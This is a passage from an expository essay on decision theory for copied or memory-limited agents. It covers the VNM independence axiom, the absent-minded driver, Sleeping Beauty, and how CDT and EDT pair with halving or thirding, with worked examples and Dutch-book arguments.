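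An agent that presses X both times expects 2p × $100. An agent that presses Y both times has a 2p − p² chance of at least one success, so it expects (2p − p²) × $150. If p is 0.5, Y is better, by $112.50 to $100. If p is 0.8, X is better, by $160 to $144. The two are equal at p = 2/3.

This looks like a violation of independence, because an agent that prefers $150 to $100 should also prefer a chance p of $150 to the same chance of $100, whatever p is. The commenter replied that button Y doesn't offer a chance p of $150. When p is 0.8 and the agent always presses Y, the chance of a payout is 0.8 on the first visit and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 on the second, or 0.48 on average. A 0.48 chance of $150 is worth $72, which is less than the $80 from pressing X.

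That answer preserves the axiom, but the figure of 0.48 is correct only for an agent that presses Y on both visits. If it presses X on the other visit, Y pays with probability 0.8 and is worth $120. The agent therefore can't assign a lottery to a single press of Y until it knows what it does on the other visit. The VNM theorem doesn't determine which lottery to assign, because it takes lotteries as given.

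The agent would do best to press each button once, for $200, but it can't tell the visits apart. It can still randomise, and if it presses Y with probability y independently on each visit, its expected payoff is 160 + 80y − 96y² dollars. The maximum is about $176.67, at y = 5/12, which is more than either fixed policy earns.

### Mixing plans and mixing acts

The best reply to Dai, which applies to all of these examples, is that the VNM axioms govern preferences among lotteries over *complete histories*, including what happens to every copy, and that copying gives an agent no reason to violate them there. One commenter on Dai's post made a version of this reply, saying that being at a different location is a different state of the world. That is wrong as stated, because one world can contain both locations, but a history that covers both avoids the problem. Piccione and Rubinstein set up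 their decision problems this way. They assume that the agent's preferences among lotteries over the ends of the decision tree satisfy the VNM axioms, and they derive the driver's paradox while keeping that assumption.

The reply needs an explanation of how randomising can be strictly better than every fixed policy, and the driver's two exits provide one. A driver who obeys a single coin toss at both exits is using a mixed strategy, an ordinary mixture of the two fixed plans, and so can expect a payoff of at most 1. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that an agent that maximises expected utility can't strictly prefer a mixed strategy to every plan in the mixture.

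The driver's best policy, which needs a separate coin at each exit, leads to a quite different lottery over destinations (p is the chance of continuing):

| | Disaster (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for both exits, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A separate coin at each exit, p = 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

Neither fixed plan gets the driver home, so no mixture of the two can either, but flipping a separate coin each time gets the driver home two times in nine. The independence axiom doesn't apply here, because it compares a mixture with its components, and the lottery in the second row isn't a mixture of "always exit" and "always continue". The envelope player doesn't violate the axiom either, because picking red or blue at random each day produces sequences of colours that neither fixed plan could produce.

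Randomising separately at each decision doesn't always help. In an example from *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), a player, Bob, combines two fixed policies this way. Half the time he gets an outcome that neither policy could have produced and loses 10, which lowers his expected payoff to −5. If he had picked one of the two policies at random and followed it throughout, no new outcomes could have arisen.

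Whether an agent can use a single coin for all decision points or a separate coin for each depends on what its copies share. With a single coin, every copy must have access to the same result. Tewolde and colleagues leave such strategies out of their study because they imply a form of memory that the agents are supposed to lack. Separate coins require no memory, but the copies' random numbers must be independent. In the vaccine example without button C, two copies that each toss a fair coin between A and B get different vaccines half the time, and so succeed with probability 3/4. If they share the coin, they always get the same vaccine and succeed with probability 1/2.

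Expected utility is linear in the probabilities of histories, but the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all the acts along it. If the agent chooses the same act twice in one information set, that act's probability appears twice in the product, which gives the driver's p² term. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) describes the general result that expected utility is a polynomial with a variable for each information set. If a history passes through ten indistinguishable decision points, the polynomial can contain a term in p¹⁰.

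A commenter on Dai's post explained the difference by counting possibilities. Two players with three options each can make nine combinations of choices, and an agent can have any preferences among the nine. One could instead list six possibilities, three for each player, and give each player's three a share of the total probability. The probability of "being" a player is then that player's share. But six separate values can't express a preference about how the choices combine, such as the preference for different vaccines. The list of nine can express it, but each entry belongs to both players, so "the probability of being the first player" has no meaning. These two lists are Dai's two options for the letters in the formula.

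The VNM theorem still holds as a theorem about lotteries over histories, and none of the examples contains an agent that must violate its axioms. It also remains relevant, because the best policy depends on the kind of utility that the theorem supplies. If home is worth h instead of 4, a driver who continues with probability p has an expected payoff of hp − (h−1)p². The best policy is to continue with probability h/(2(h−1)) if h is more than 2, and always to continue otherwise. Ranking home above the motel and the motel above disaster isn't enough to choose between these policies. The driver needs to know whether home is more than twice as good as the motel, on a scale where disaster is 0, and an agent learns such things from its preferences among lotteries.

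The theorem doesn't provide a way for one instance to choose an act. It can be used to rank the lotteries that result from whole policies, but an instance in the middle of a history controls one act, or perhaps all the acts of its copies, and the axioms don't settle which. Dai was right that the usual procedure of valuing each location separately and averaging can fail, but the VNM axioms never justified using that procedure for locations.

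### States that depend on the act

The procedure does have a basis in Savage's theory of states and acts. A driver at an exit who treats the two exits as states gets this table:

| | This is the first exit | This is the second exit |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 |
| Continue | 4 or 1, depending on the next choice | 1 |

Savage's theory requires every cell to have a definite outcome and the probabilities of the columns not to depend on the row. One cell here has no definite outcome, because the result of continuing at the first exit depends on what the driver does at the second. If the acts are instead "always exit" and "always continue", that cell contains 1, but the probabilities of the columns then depend on the row. The second column has probability 0 for a driver who always exits and 1/2 for one who always continues.

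This is a separate failure from the one Dai alleged. The vaccine example doesn't have it, because both copies exist whatever they press.

The driver's problem does have states with neither defect, but they are pairs of random numbers rather than locations. One number between 0 and 1 is drawn in advance for each exit, and the driver continues past an exit if its number is below p. The two numbers don't depend on p, and together with p they determine where the trip ends. If p is 2/3 and both numbers are below 2/3, for example, the driver ends up at the motel. The sure-thing principle also holds for these states. Someone comparing p = 2/3 with p = 1/3 can ignore all cases where the first number is above 2/3, since both policies then lead to disaster.

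A contributor to the discussion *approaching logical probability* pointed out that Savage's theorem requires probabilities for whatever determines the outcome. In the driver's problem, the strategy and chance together determine the outcome, so the probability of an outcome given a *strategy* obeys the theorem even where the probability given a single act does not. This requires "act" to mean a policy for every exit. A driver deciding what to do at one exit must therefore evaluate the policy instead of the single act, but CDT denies that the policy is the right thing to evaluate.

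### Violations for the sake of fairness

People disputed the independence axiom long before anyone asked about copies. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to applying it to choices a society makes for its members, because a society might care whether everyone had a fair chance. In a later version by Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to one of them outright. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the coin toss and giving the treat to either child, so her preference for the toss violates the axiom.

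The reader who questioned Dai in 2024 noticed that the vaccine example has the same form. A person is indifferent between both copies getting A and both getting B, and prefers something that looks like a mixture of the two. In both cases, the standard defence of the axiom is to describe the outcomes more fully. Benja Fallenstein argued in *Why you must maximize expected utility* that someone who cares how a choice was made should count that as part of the outcome. "Her son got the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "her son got the treat because she picked him".

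A LessWrong contributor writing as Academian defended the mother differently, arguing that indifference in the VNM sense means only that she wouldn't give up any probability of the things that matter more to her to get the toss. She can still like the toss a little. This defence may work for a small preference for fairness, but it doesn't work for the vaccines, where pressing C raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1.

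A known problem with fuller descriptions is that if anything can be part of an outcome, no behaviour could ever violate independence, so the axiom rules nothing out. This problem is less serious for copying than for fairness. It is a reasonable worry about the mother, because her outcome has to include what *might* have happened to the other child. In the vaccine example, which vaccine the other copy received is an ordinary fact about the actual world, and both copies care about it for an ordinary reason.

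Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, rejects the axiom for a reason closer to the mother's. Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which would be much better for him and no better than Boston for her. They decide to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the chance of California already benefits Bob so much.

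Under Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", the couple multiplies Alice's expected utility by Bob's instead of adding them, if both count equally. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 3, 2 and 2 to Alice and 1, 2 and 10 to Bob. Boston scores 2 × 2 = 4 and Atlanta scores 3 × 1 = 3, so the couple prefers Boston in a choice between those two. With an 80% chance of California, the plan that falls back on Atlanta gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 18.0. The plan that falls back on Boston gives them 2 and 8.4, for a product of 16.8. This violates independence, because adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed the couple's preference.

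This violates independence even when outcomes are complete histories, unless the description of living in Atlanta includes a job that Bob didn't get. The couple's choice in the actual world depends on a possible world that didn't come about. Dai's argument assumed that such worlds don't matter, and used this to distinguish possible worlds from locations. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, challenged that distinction in the original discussion. Nesov regarded independence as only an approximation for any kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds might in effect trade with each other.

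In Nesov's example, a chance event with even odds decides which of two agents will exist, and each can produce either a modest benefit by its own standards or a larger one by the other's. If those benefits are 1 and 3, each agent's expected benefit before the event is 0.5 if both would serve themselves and 1.5 if they would serve each other. Someone choosing a policy for both agents beforehand would have them serve each other, and could reach that conclusion by maximising expected utility. The conflict arises when an agent already knows it exists and asks why it should help one that doesn't.

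### The 2026 dispute over dropping the axiom

Interest in rejecting independence revived in March 2026 with the LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom*, which compares the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove that postulate from the others, until some dropped it and found consistent new geometries. The essay proposes doing the same with the independence axiom in decision theory.

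It mainly disputes the argument that an agent must satisfy independence to avoid exploitation. In the version of Allais's hundred-ticket lottery where tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, many people prefer the gamble on $2,500 to the safer $2,400. Someone with this preference might pay a cent to swap the safer option for the gamble. If they then learn that their ticket is one of the first 34, the safer option now guarantees $2,400, and they might pay another cent to swap back. They would then hold the option they started with and have lost two cents.

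In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that independence follows from two assumptions. One is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent carries out the plan it made. The other is consequentialism, which means that at each decision the agent considers only what can still happen. The essay points out that the trader's scheme works only if the agent abandons its plan, so an agent can escape it by keeping to the plan and giving up consequentialism. The philosopher Edward McClennen had defended this as "resolute choice" in 1990. A resolute person who paid for the gamble would refuse to swap back.

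The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that a resolute agent must either act against its own preferences at the moment of choice or change those preferences, in which case it has not defended the ones it began with. The essay replies that an agent can have one unchanging preference about the whole course of events. Thornley also pointed out that an agent that violates independence may pay for something it could have kept for free, even if it predicts its later choices and plans around them. The essay had claimed that this strategy was safe, and now acknowledges the mistake. Another reader argued that anyone who gives up consequentialism misses out on gains they could have had, and that this loss is what makes exploitation bad.

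An expected utility maximiser that remembers everything and updates in the standard way will carry out its plan, which is a large part of the independence axiom's appeal. But satisfying the axiom doesn't guarantee this for an agent with imperfect recall, such as the absent-minded driver. The driver's preferences among histories satisfy independence, yet maximising expected payoff on current beliefs at an exit can still lead the driver away from the plan. Dropping the axiom wouldn't help, because the departure from the plan comes from the driver's beliefs at the exit and from what the driver takes a single choice to control.

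The essay's example of a better rule is ergodicity economics, which evaluates a gamble by the growth it would produce over a long series of similar gambles. Several readers doubted that this violates independence. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth satisfies the axiom, and it will bet differently when its gains compound than when they add up. The essay's author replied that this rule agrees with ergodicity economics only when gains compound. Even if that is right, the disagreement is about a single agent's wealth, so it doesn't show that copying breaks the axiom.

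The essay brings in copies through updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent uses its prior beliefs to choose a whole policy. In 2022 Garrabrant had commented that every argument for utility functions he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about a possible world once it observes that it isn't in it. UDT doesn't assume this, and the essay presents it as a second line of research that leads away from independence. One reader disagreed, arguing that an agent that follows a good policy may look, from the standpoint of CDT, as though it violates the axiom in a particular situation, but can still have an ordinary utility function and obey independence when choosing among policies. The driver who sticks to 2/3 is an example.

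The essay's author later drew a distinction that supports the objection. How to value a lottery over outcomes, where independence applies, is a separate question from which lottery an act leads to, which CDT, EDT and UDT answer differently. The author said that the essay was about the first question and that any answer to one could be combined with any answer to the other. If so, UDT is no evidence against the axiom. The vaccines, the two buttons and the exits all raise the second question, and an agent could answer it by evaluating policies while keeping VNM preferences among the resulting lotteries.

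Dai joined the discussion to say that UDT had come partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. The 2009 post had argued that the axiom fails for uncertainty about location, and Nesov had extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty. Dai wrote up UDT two months later with that exchange in mind, but kept expected utility maximisation for uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as what a given program will output. Dai had marked this as a placeholder until someone found the right way to handle such uncertainty, and said in 2026 that the problem was, to Dai's knowledge, still open.

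## The probability of being one copy rather than another

A copy evaluating its own act, rather than a policy for all copies, needs a probability for each position it might occupy. If there were a correct rule for setting these probabilities, an AI could perhaps keep the ordinary expected utility calculation. Most of the search for such a rule has focused on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

### Sleeping Beauty

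Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? A program that runs once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails faces the same question.

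Halfers answer 1/2. They point out that Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake, and waking is compatible with either result. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, about 50 of the 150 wakings would follow heads.

Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000 without relying on repetition. Suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would know that nobody had tossed the fair coin yet, so she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Monday and heads" and "Monday and tails" must therefore have been equally probable before she learned the day. "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" are also equally probable, since nothing in her experience favours either. Each of the three possibilities therefore has a probability of 1/3.

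Both answers follow from general rules. Let P(W) be the probability of a possible world W before the experiment, and let n(W) be the number of points in W at which the agent would have exactly its present memories and observations. Thirding gives W the probability

P(W) × n(W) / Σ P(V) × n(V), summed over all worlds V.

For heads, this is (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 2) = 1/3. Halving replaces n(W) in the formula with 1 if W contains any such point and 0 if it doesn't, so heads gets ½ / (½ + ½) = 1/2. Its full name is generalised double halving, because Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes and still does if she then learns that it is Monday.

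David Lewis defended a different kind of halving. On his view, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half between the two tails wakings. If she learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday waking, and her probability for heads rises to 2/3. A bookmaker can exploit this. On Sunday he sells her a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. On Monday he tells her the day and sells her a ticket for 20 that pays 30 on heads. Each price is fair by her beliefs at the time, but she pays 35 and gets back 30 however the coin lands. Conitzer (2015) notes in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that Kai Draper and Joel Pust devised a set of bets of this kind, and that it does not work against double halfers.

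In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) objects to Lewis's view by supposing that Beauty dreams. While dreaming, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2. She then wakes and learns that the researchers woke her today, which lowers her probability for heads. For instance, if she dreams on both days and assigns 1/4 to each combination of day and coin result, waking rules out "Tuesday and heads" and lowers her probability for heads to 1/3.

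Double halving also has a problem that matters for software. In a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, Beauty sees a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue sheet on the other, and a second fair coin decides the order. If she sees red, three equally probable worlds remain: heads with red on Monday, tails with red on Monday, and tails with red on Tuesday. Halving now gives heads 1/3. The same is true if she sees blue, so she can predict on Sunday that her probability for heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3 whichever colour she sees. A random serial number would have the same effect on a program. Some halfers reject this way of extending their view, and the philosopher John Pittard has argued that Beauty should still give heads 1/2. Thirding gives 1/3 with or without the paper.

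### Equal shares for duplicates

The two formulas distribute probability among worlds, but they don't divide a world's share among the positions inside it. Dr Evil's problem in Elga's story is entirely about that division. He learns that he has a duplicate with the same experiences, and that his enemies will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga's principle of indifference holds that positions in one world deserve equal probability if their occupants can't tell them apart. Dr Evil should therefore give probability 1/2 to being the duplicate, so he has a strong reason to surrender.

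Elga argued for the principle with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 0.1 chance of landing heads. In one version, both men wake whatever the result. In another, only Al wakes if it lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga thinks that whoever wakes in the second version has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 0.1. So in the first version, someone who learned "either it was heads and I am Al, or it was tails and I am the duplicate" should also give heads 0.1. If a is the probability of being Al, and the coin is independent of who one is, then

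0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

and the only solution is a = 1/2.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the claim about the second version. Someone who wakes there learns that the coin landed heads exactly if he is Al, so the probability of heads, which was known, now depends on the probability that he is Al, which is not. Weatherson compares this to a race with six horses, where a friend has picked a horse by rolling a die. When you hear the friend celebrate, you learn that the die showed the number of the winning horse. The probability that it showed 2 was 1/6, but now it depends on how good horse 2 is, and you may know nothing about that.

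Weatherson would represent this kind of ignorance by a range of probabilities. Al could give "I am Al" and "I am the duplicate" the same range, say 0.2 to 0.8, and so treat them alike without giving each exactly 1/2. But ranges may not settle a decision. If Dr Evil's probability of being the duplicate could be anything from 0 to 1, expected utility does not determine whether he should surrender.

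Indifference also leads to strange results with infinitely many duplicates. Suppose the duplicates are numbered from 0, and each lives through infinitely many periods, also numbered from 0, with its memory wiped in between. If you learned that your duplicate number was 57, only 58 of the possible period numbers would be no larger, and infinitely many would be larger. Indifference would make you certain that your period number was larger. But if you learned your period number first, the same reasoning would make you certain that your duplicate number was at least as large. Weatherson takes this as good but not conclusive evidence against the principle. The argument has less force for an AI that knows it has a finite number of copies, such as exactly two.

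Adlam goes further, arguing that location probabilities only encode what an agent cares about. Suppose someone makes five copies of a person, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feeds each in proportion to its number during a year-long coma. Each copy wakes and bets on which number it has before it can find out how heavy it is. To win as many bets as possible, all five should bet on 1, because two copies have that number. But if they care about each copy in proportion to its mass, and mass is proportional to the number, they should all bet on 10. They then act as though each had a 10/18 chance of being the heaviest copy.

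No series of experiments could show that one of these goals was mistaken. If an experiment followed "the same" copy from trial to trial, that copy would have a history that identified it, so the question would no longer be purely about location. Adlam thinks this view supports double halving in Sleeping Beauty, where the coin toss has an ordinary probability and only the day is a matter of location.

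### Two programs that must choose alike

Even a copy that knows where it is may be unsure what its choice determines. Suppose two instances of a deterministic program run on distant machines with identical inputs. Each wants money only for its own account, and can either send the other a million dollars, at no cost to itself, or take a thousand dollars. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each instance gains a thousand by taking, whatever the other does, but if both take, each ends up with a thousand instead of the million they would each get if both sent.

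Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking. If the other instance sends with probability s, sending is worth 1,000,000s and taking is worth 1,000,000s + 1,000. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends sending, because the instance can be certain that the other will make the same choice. By that calculation, sending is worth 1,000,000 and taking is worth 1,000.

The case for EDT is that the two instances cannot act differently. If s is 0.01, sending is worth $10,000 under CDT, although any program that sends in this situation receives a million. The case for CDT is that nothing one instance does can affect the other machine. An observer who could see the other instance's choice would advise taking the thousand, whatever that choice was. A causal decision theorist can admit that programs that send end up richer, but say this is because they have more generous partners.

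The two theories would still disagree if the machines were labelled and each instance knew where it was, as long as the program decided in the same way whichever label it saw. In some problems, though, uncertainty about location brings the theories closer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines agents that follow CDT but think they may be inside a predictor's simulation, where their choice could affect what the predictor does.

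The two instances have different goals, which makes this case harder than the absent-minded driver problem, where the choices at both exits serve one goal. In the driver problem, CDT and EDT can recommend the same policy, but only if they use different rules for assigning probabilities to the driver's location.

### Matching beliefs to decision theories

Aumann and colleagues' calculation for the driver combines CDT with thirding. On this calculation, exiting and continuing are each worth 1.6 under the 2/3 plan, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

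Under EDT, choosing a probability p at this exit is evidence of choosing the same p at the other. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so halving leaves the probabilities of the destinations the same as they were in the bar, and the best p is again 2/3. Schwarz concluded in 2008 that the paradox comes from thirding, and that anyone who applies decision theory to such cases should be a halfer. But that conclusion requires EDT, or something else that lets the choice cover both exits.

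A driver who combines EDT with thirding arrives at about 0.53 instead, because the combination counts the number of exits twice. EDT already credits the choice with what happens at both exits, and thirding then gives extra weight to trips that reach both.

CDT with halving makes the opposite mistake, and the driver continues too often. If the driver expects to continue with probability c, halving gives a probability of c/2 to being at the second exit. Exiting is then worth 2c, and continuing is worth 4 − 4.5c + 1.5c². These are equal when c is about 0.74, so the driver continues with that probability.

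| | Thirding | Halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2/3, worth 1.333 | 0.74, worth 1.316 |
| EDT | 0.53, worth 1.275 | 2/3, worth 1.333 |

The table shows the chance of continuing under each combination and its expected payoff as judged from the bar. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, returned to the four combinations and called their solutions "interestingly different". Two of them give 2/3 here, but for different reasons. EDT with halving ranks 2/3 above every other probability, while CDT with thirding ranks no other probability above it, but only once the driver expects to follow it.

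### Bets that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket for 15 that pays 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another for 10 that pays 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she pays 25 and gets back 20, and if it lands tails, she pays 35 and gets back 30, so she loses 5 either way.

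Everyone should accept the Sunday ticket, at least with a tiny discount. Whether Beauty accepts the ticket offered at each waking depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs:

- CDT with halving values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, so a tiny discount is enough to sell it.
- EDT with halving also counts the ticket she would buy at the other tails waking, and gets ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5.
- CDT with thirding gets ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10 = −3.33.

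Only the first of these agents loses money. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), a defence of halving, accepts that a halfer who follows CDT loses money on Hitchcock's bets, but argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs generalised the result in 2010. Suppose an agent is offered a bet with net payoff X(W) at each of the n(W) wakings in world W. EDT multiplies the payoff by n(W), because accepting once means accepting every time. Thirding instead multiplies the probability of the world by n(W). An agent who does exactly one of these accepts the bet when Σ P(W) × n(W) × X(W) is positive, as would someone judging the policy on Sunday. Briggs proved that EDT with halving and CDT with thirding are both safe from Dutch books in such cases.

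An agent who combines EDT with thirding can lose money. She refuses Hitchcock's second ticket but overvalues bets on tails. Suppose Beauty is offered, at each waking, a bet that wins 10 on tails and loses 30 on heads. EDT counts the winnings from both tails wakings, so she values the bet at ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 30 = 3.33 and accepts. If she also bet 25 on heads at even odds on Sunday, she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands.

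These arguments require that Beauty can't work out what day it is from the bookmaker's offers. If he sold a ticket only on Mondays, she would know it was Monday when he offered her one. Hitchcock's bookmaker therefore goes to sleep, wakes and forgets along with her. Likewise, if a bookmaker makes an offer to only one of two copies, that copy can work out which one it is.

### Copies that differ but decide alike

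Briggs assumed that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes. Conitzer dropped this assumption and found a Dutch book against EDT that works whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder.

In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days. A coin toss determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second toss determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Then, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if the two rooms are opposite colours. If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 however the coins land.

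Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. The remaining possible worlds are white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one white room, so each has probability 1/3 under both halving and thirding. The probability of "opposite" is therefore 2/3. Under CDT, the ticket's expected return is ⅔ × 33 = 22, which is less than its price of 24, so she doesn't buy. But she has no reason to decide differently in a black room, so under EDT, buying now is evidence that she also buys there. If the second coin landed "opposite", she then expects to gain 9 in each room, or 18 in total. Otherwise she loses 24 once. The expected value of buying is ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she buys.

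Always buying this ticket loses 3 on average, as judged before the experiment. When Beauty sees white walls, she rules out the only case in which buying in a black room loses money, which is a black room followed by a grey one. She still counts the gains from black rooms in the other worlds. In the original puzzle, EDT counts an act several times and halving doesn't count wakings, and these two effects cancel out. Conitzer, arguing as a thirder, calls both mistakes. Here only EDT's multiple counting remains, because the white and black rooms are alike for the purposes of the decision but Beauty can tell them apart.

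An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by treating a choice in a white room as no evidence about choices in black rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see someone being kind to a person on their left, we expect them to be kind to people on their right too. In software, the choices can be even more closely linked, since a programmer can write code that reads the room's colour but never uses it.

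Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer describes two Beauties, one for white rooms and one for black, who share a bank account and can't communicate. Each wakes alone with probability 1/4, and both wake with probability 1/2. The bets work as before, so two running copies with different labels could lose money this way. Conitzer is less sure that this shows irrationality, because groups of rational agents can end up with outcomes that none of them wants. But the usual examples of this involve people with different goals, and these two have the same goal.

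One repair is to count white and black rooms as a single kind of decision point when setting probabilities. All four worlds then contain such a point, so halving gives "opposite" a probability of 1/2, and buying has an expected value of ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3. This protects Beauty's money, but it requires her to ignore the colour of her room, which she can see.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends EDT with thirding, among other combinations, against the objections about Dutch books and double counting. It starts with someone who finds thirding convincing when there is nothing to decide. That person may reasonably ask why being offered a bet should change their belief about a coin. This gives some reason not to use bets to discover the correct belief. It is less helpful to someone designing an AI, who has to care about the losses whether or not the beliefs count as correct.

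### The argument for 0.53

Milano and Perea also used bets to defend their answer to the driver's problem, a 0.53 chance of continuing. They consider a bet on whether the driver reaches safety, meaning home or the motel. If the driver gives safety probability p in the bar and q at an exit, they prove that no Dutch book of a certain form is possible exactly when

q/(1 − q) = 2 × p/(1 − p).

An absent-minded driver who plans to continue at each exit with probability 2/3 should assign a probability of 2/3 to a safe trip while still in the bar, and 4/5 on reaching an exit. The odds double from 2:1 to 4:1 because a safe trip reaches two exits and the disastrous trip reaches only one.

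If the driver instead keeps the probability of safety at 2/3 throughout, a bet offered in the bar that wins 15 on safety and loses 30 on disaster seems fair. So does a bet offered at each exit that loses 10 on safety and wins 20 on disaster. But a driver who accepts the first bet, and the second at every exit reached, loses 5 on safety and 10 on disaster.

This supports thirding only for a driver who considers each bet separately. Milano and Perea assume the driver does so because, they argue, the driver has no immediate control over the bet at the other exit. But they get 0.53 by letting the driver choose one probability of continuing for both exits. If the driver could also choose the bets at both exits together, the driver would count the second bet twice on a safe trip, value it at −⅔ × 20 + ⅓ × 20 = −6.67, and refuse it without changing any beliefs. If the driver could instead control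 only the current exit, for driving as well as betting, the driver would be using CDT with thirding and could keep to 2/3.

They say their answer doesn't depend on EDT. They also note that the model gives 2/3 if a driver who sees an exit moves the probability of "already on the road to disaster" to the first exit of the same trip. They reject this move, which amounts to halving, because of the bets. To defend 0.53, they must therefore assume that the driver controls both exits when driving but only one when betting.

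They accept that the driver would choose 2/3 if forced to choose in the bar and would regret it on the highway. By their calculation, keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6 at an exit and switching to 0.53 about 1.67, so the driver would pay a little to switch. Someone who built a driving program with that preference would lose whatever the program paid to switch, and would also end up with a worse policy.

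### What the matched pairs guarantee

Using a matched pair doesn't ensure that an agent finds the best policy. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare three standards. The strictest is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility before anything has happened. The other two are kinds of equilibrium, meaning a policy that the agent has no reason to change at any information set it reaches:

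- In an EDT–halving equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing what it does at every point in one information set, while its policy for other information sets stays the same.
- In a CDT–thirding equilibrium, the agent can't gain by changing what it does at a single point, while its policy everywhere else, including other points in the same set, stays the same.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that every ex ante optimal policy is an EDT–halving equilibrium, and every EDT–halving equilibrium is a CDT–thirding equilibrium. An agent that has adopted the best policy will therefore keep it, whether it combines EDT with halving or CDT with thirding. Neither converse holds, so an agent can also keep a worse one.

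The three standards correspond to three kinds of optimum of the polynomial that gives a policy's expected utility. An ex ante optimal policy is its global maximum. An EDT–halving equilibrium is a blockwise maximum, where changing the probabilities at any one information set alone cannot raise expected utility. A CDT–thirding equilibrium is a first-order optimum (a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point), where shifting probability from one action to another does not raise expected utility at a positive initial rate.

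The driver example illustrates the last correspondence. If c is the chance of continuing and e is the chance of exiting, expected utility is 4ce + c². Its slope is 4e + 2c with respect to c, and 4c with respect to e. At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both slopes are 8/3. The driver reaches 5/3 exits on average. Dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 1.6, which is the value CDT with thirding assigns to both actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, each slope equals the expected number of visits to the information set times the value CDT with thirding assigns to the action.

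In some problems, the differences between the standards disappear. If a problem has only one information set, as the driver's does, every EDT–halving equilibrium is ex ante optimal. If no path crosses the same information set twice, the two kinds of equilibrium coincide. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer found that in Sleeping Beauty games where the payoffs from separate wakings add up, thirders who follow CDT maximise their ex ante expected payoff, while halfers sometimes do not. When payoffs add up and Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes, expected utility is linear in the policy, so a first-order optimum is also a global one.

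The two robots with buttons fall outside this safe class, because the effect of pressing one button depends on whether the other is pressed. Leaving both buttons alone is an equilibrium worth 2 for robots that use CDT with thirding, while robots that use EDT with halving choose the policy worth 10.

A three-action example from Tewolde and colleagues separates all three standards. In terms of a program, it goes like this. The owner asks the program to answer L, C or R:

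- If it answers C, the job ends and is worth nothing.
- If it answers L, the owner erases its memory of the question and asks again. The job is then worth nothing unless it answers R this time.
- After an answer of R, whether it came first or second, the owner asks the program to choose X or Y. The program can't tell whether it answered L earlier.

The sequence L, R, X is worth 5, the sequence R, Y is worth 1, and every other sequence is worth 0. If l and r are the chances of answering L and R, and x and y are the chances of choosing X and Y, the expected utility is 5lrx + ry.

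The best policy is to answer L or R with equal probability and then choose X. This policy is worth 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4.

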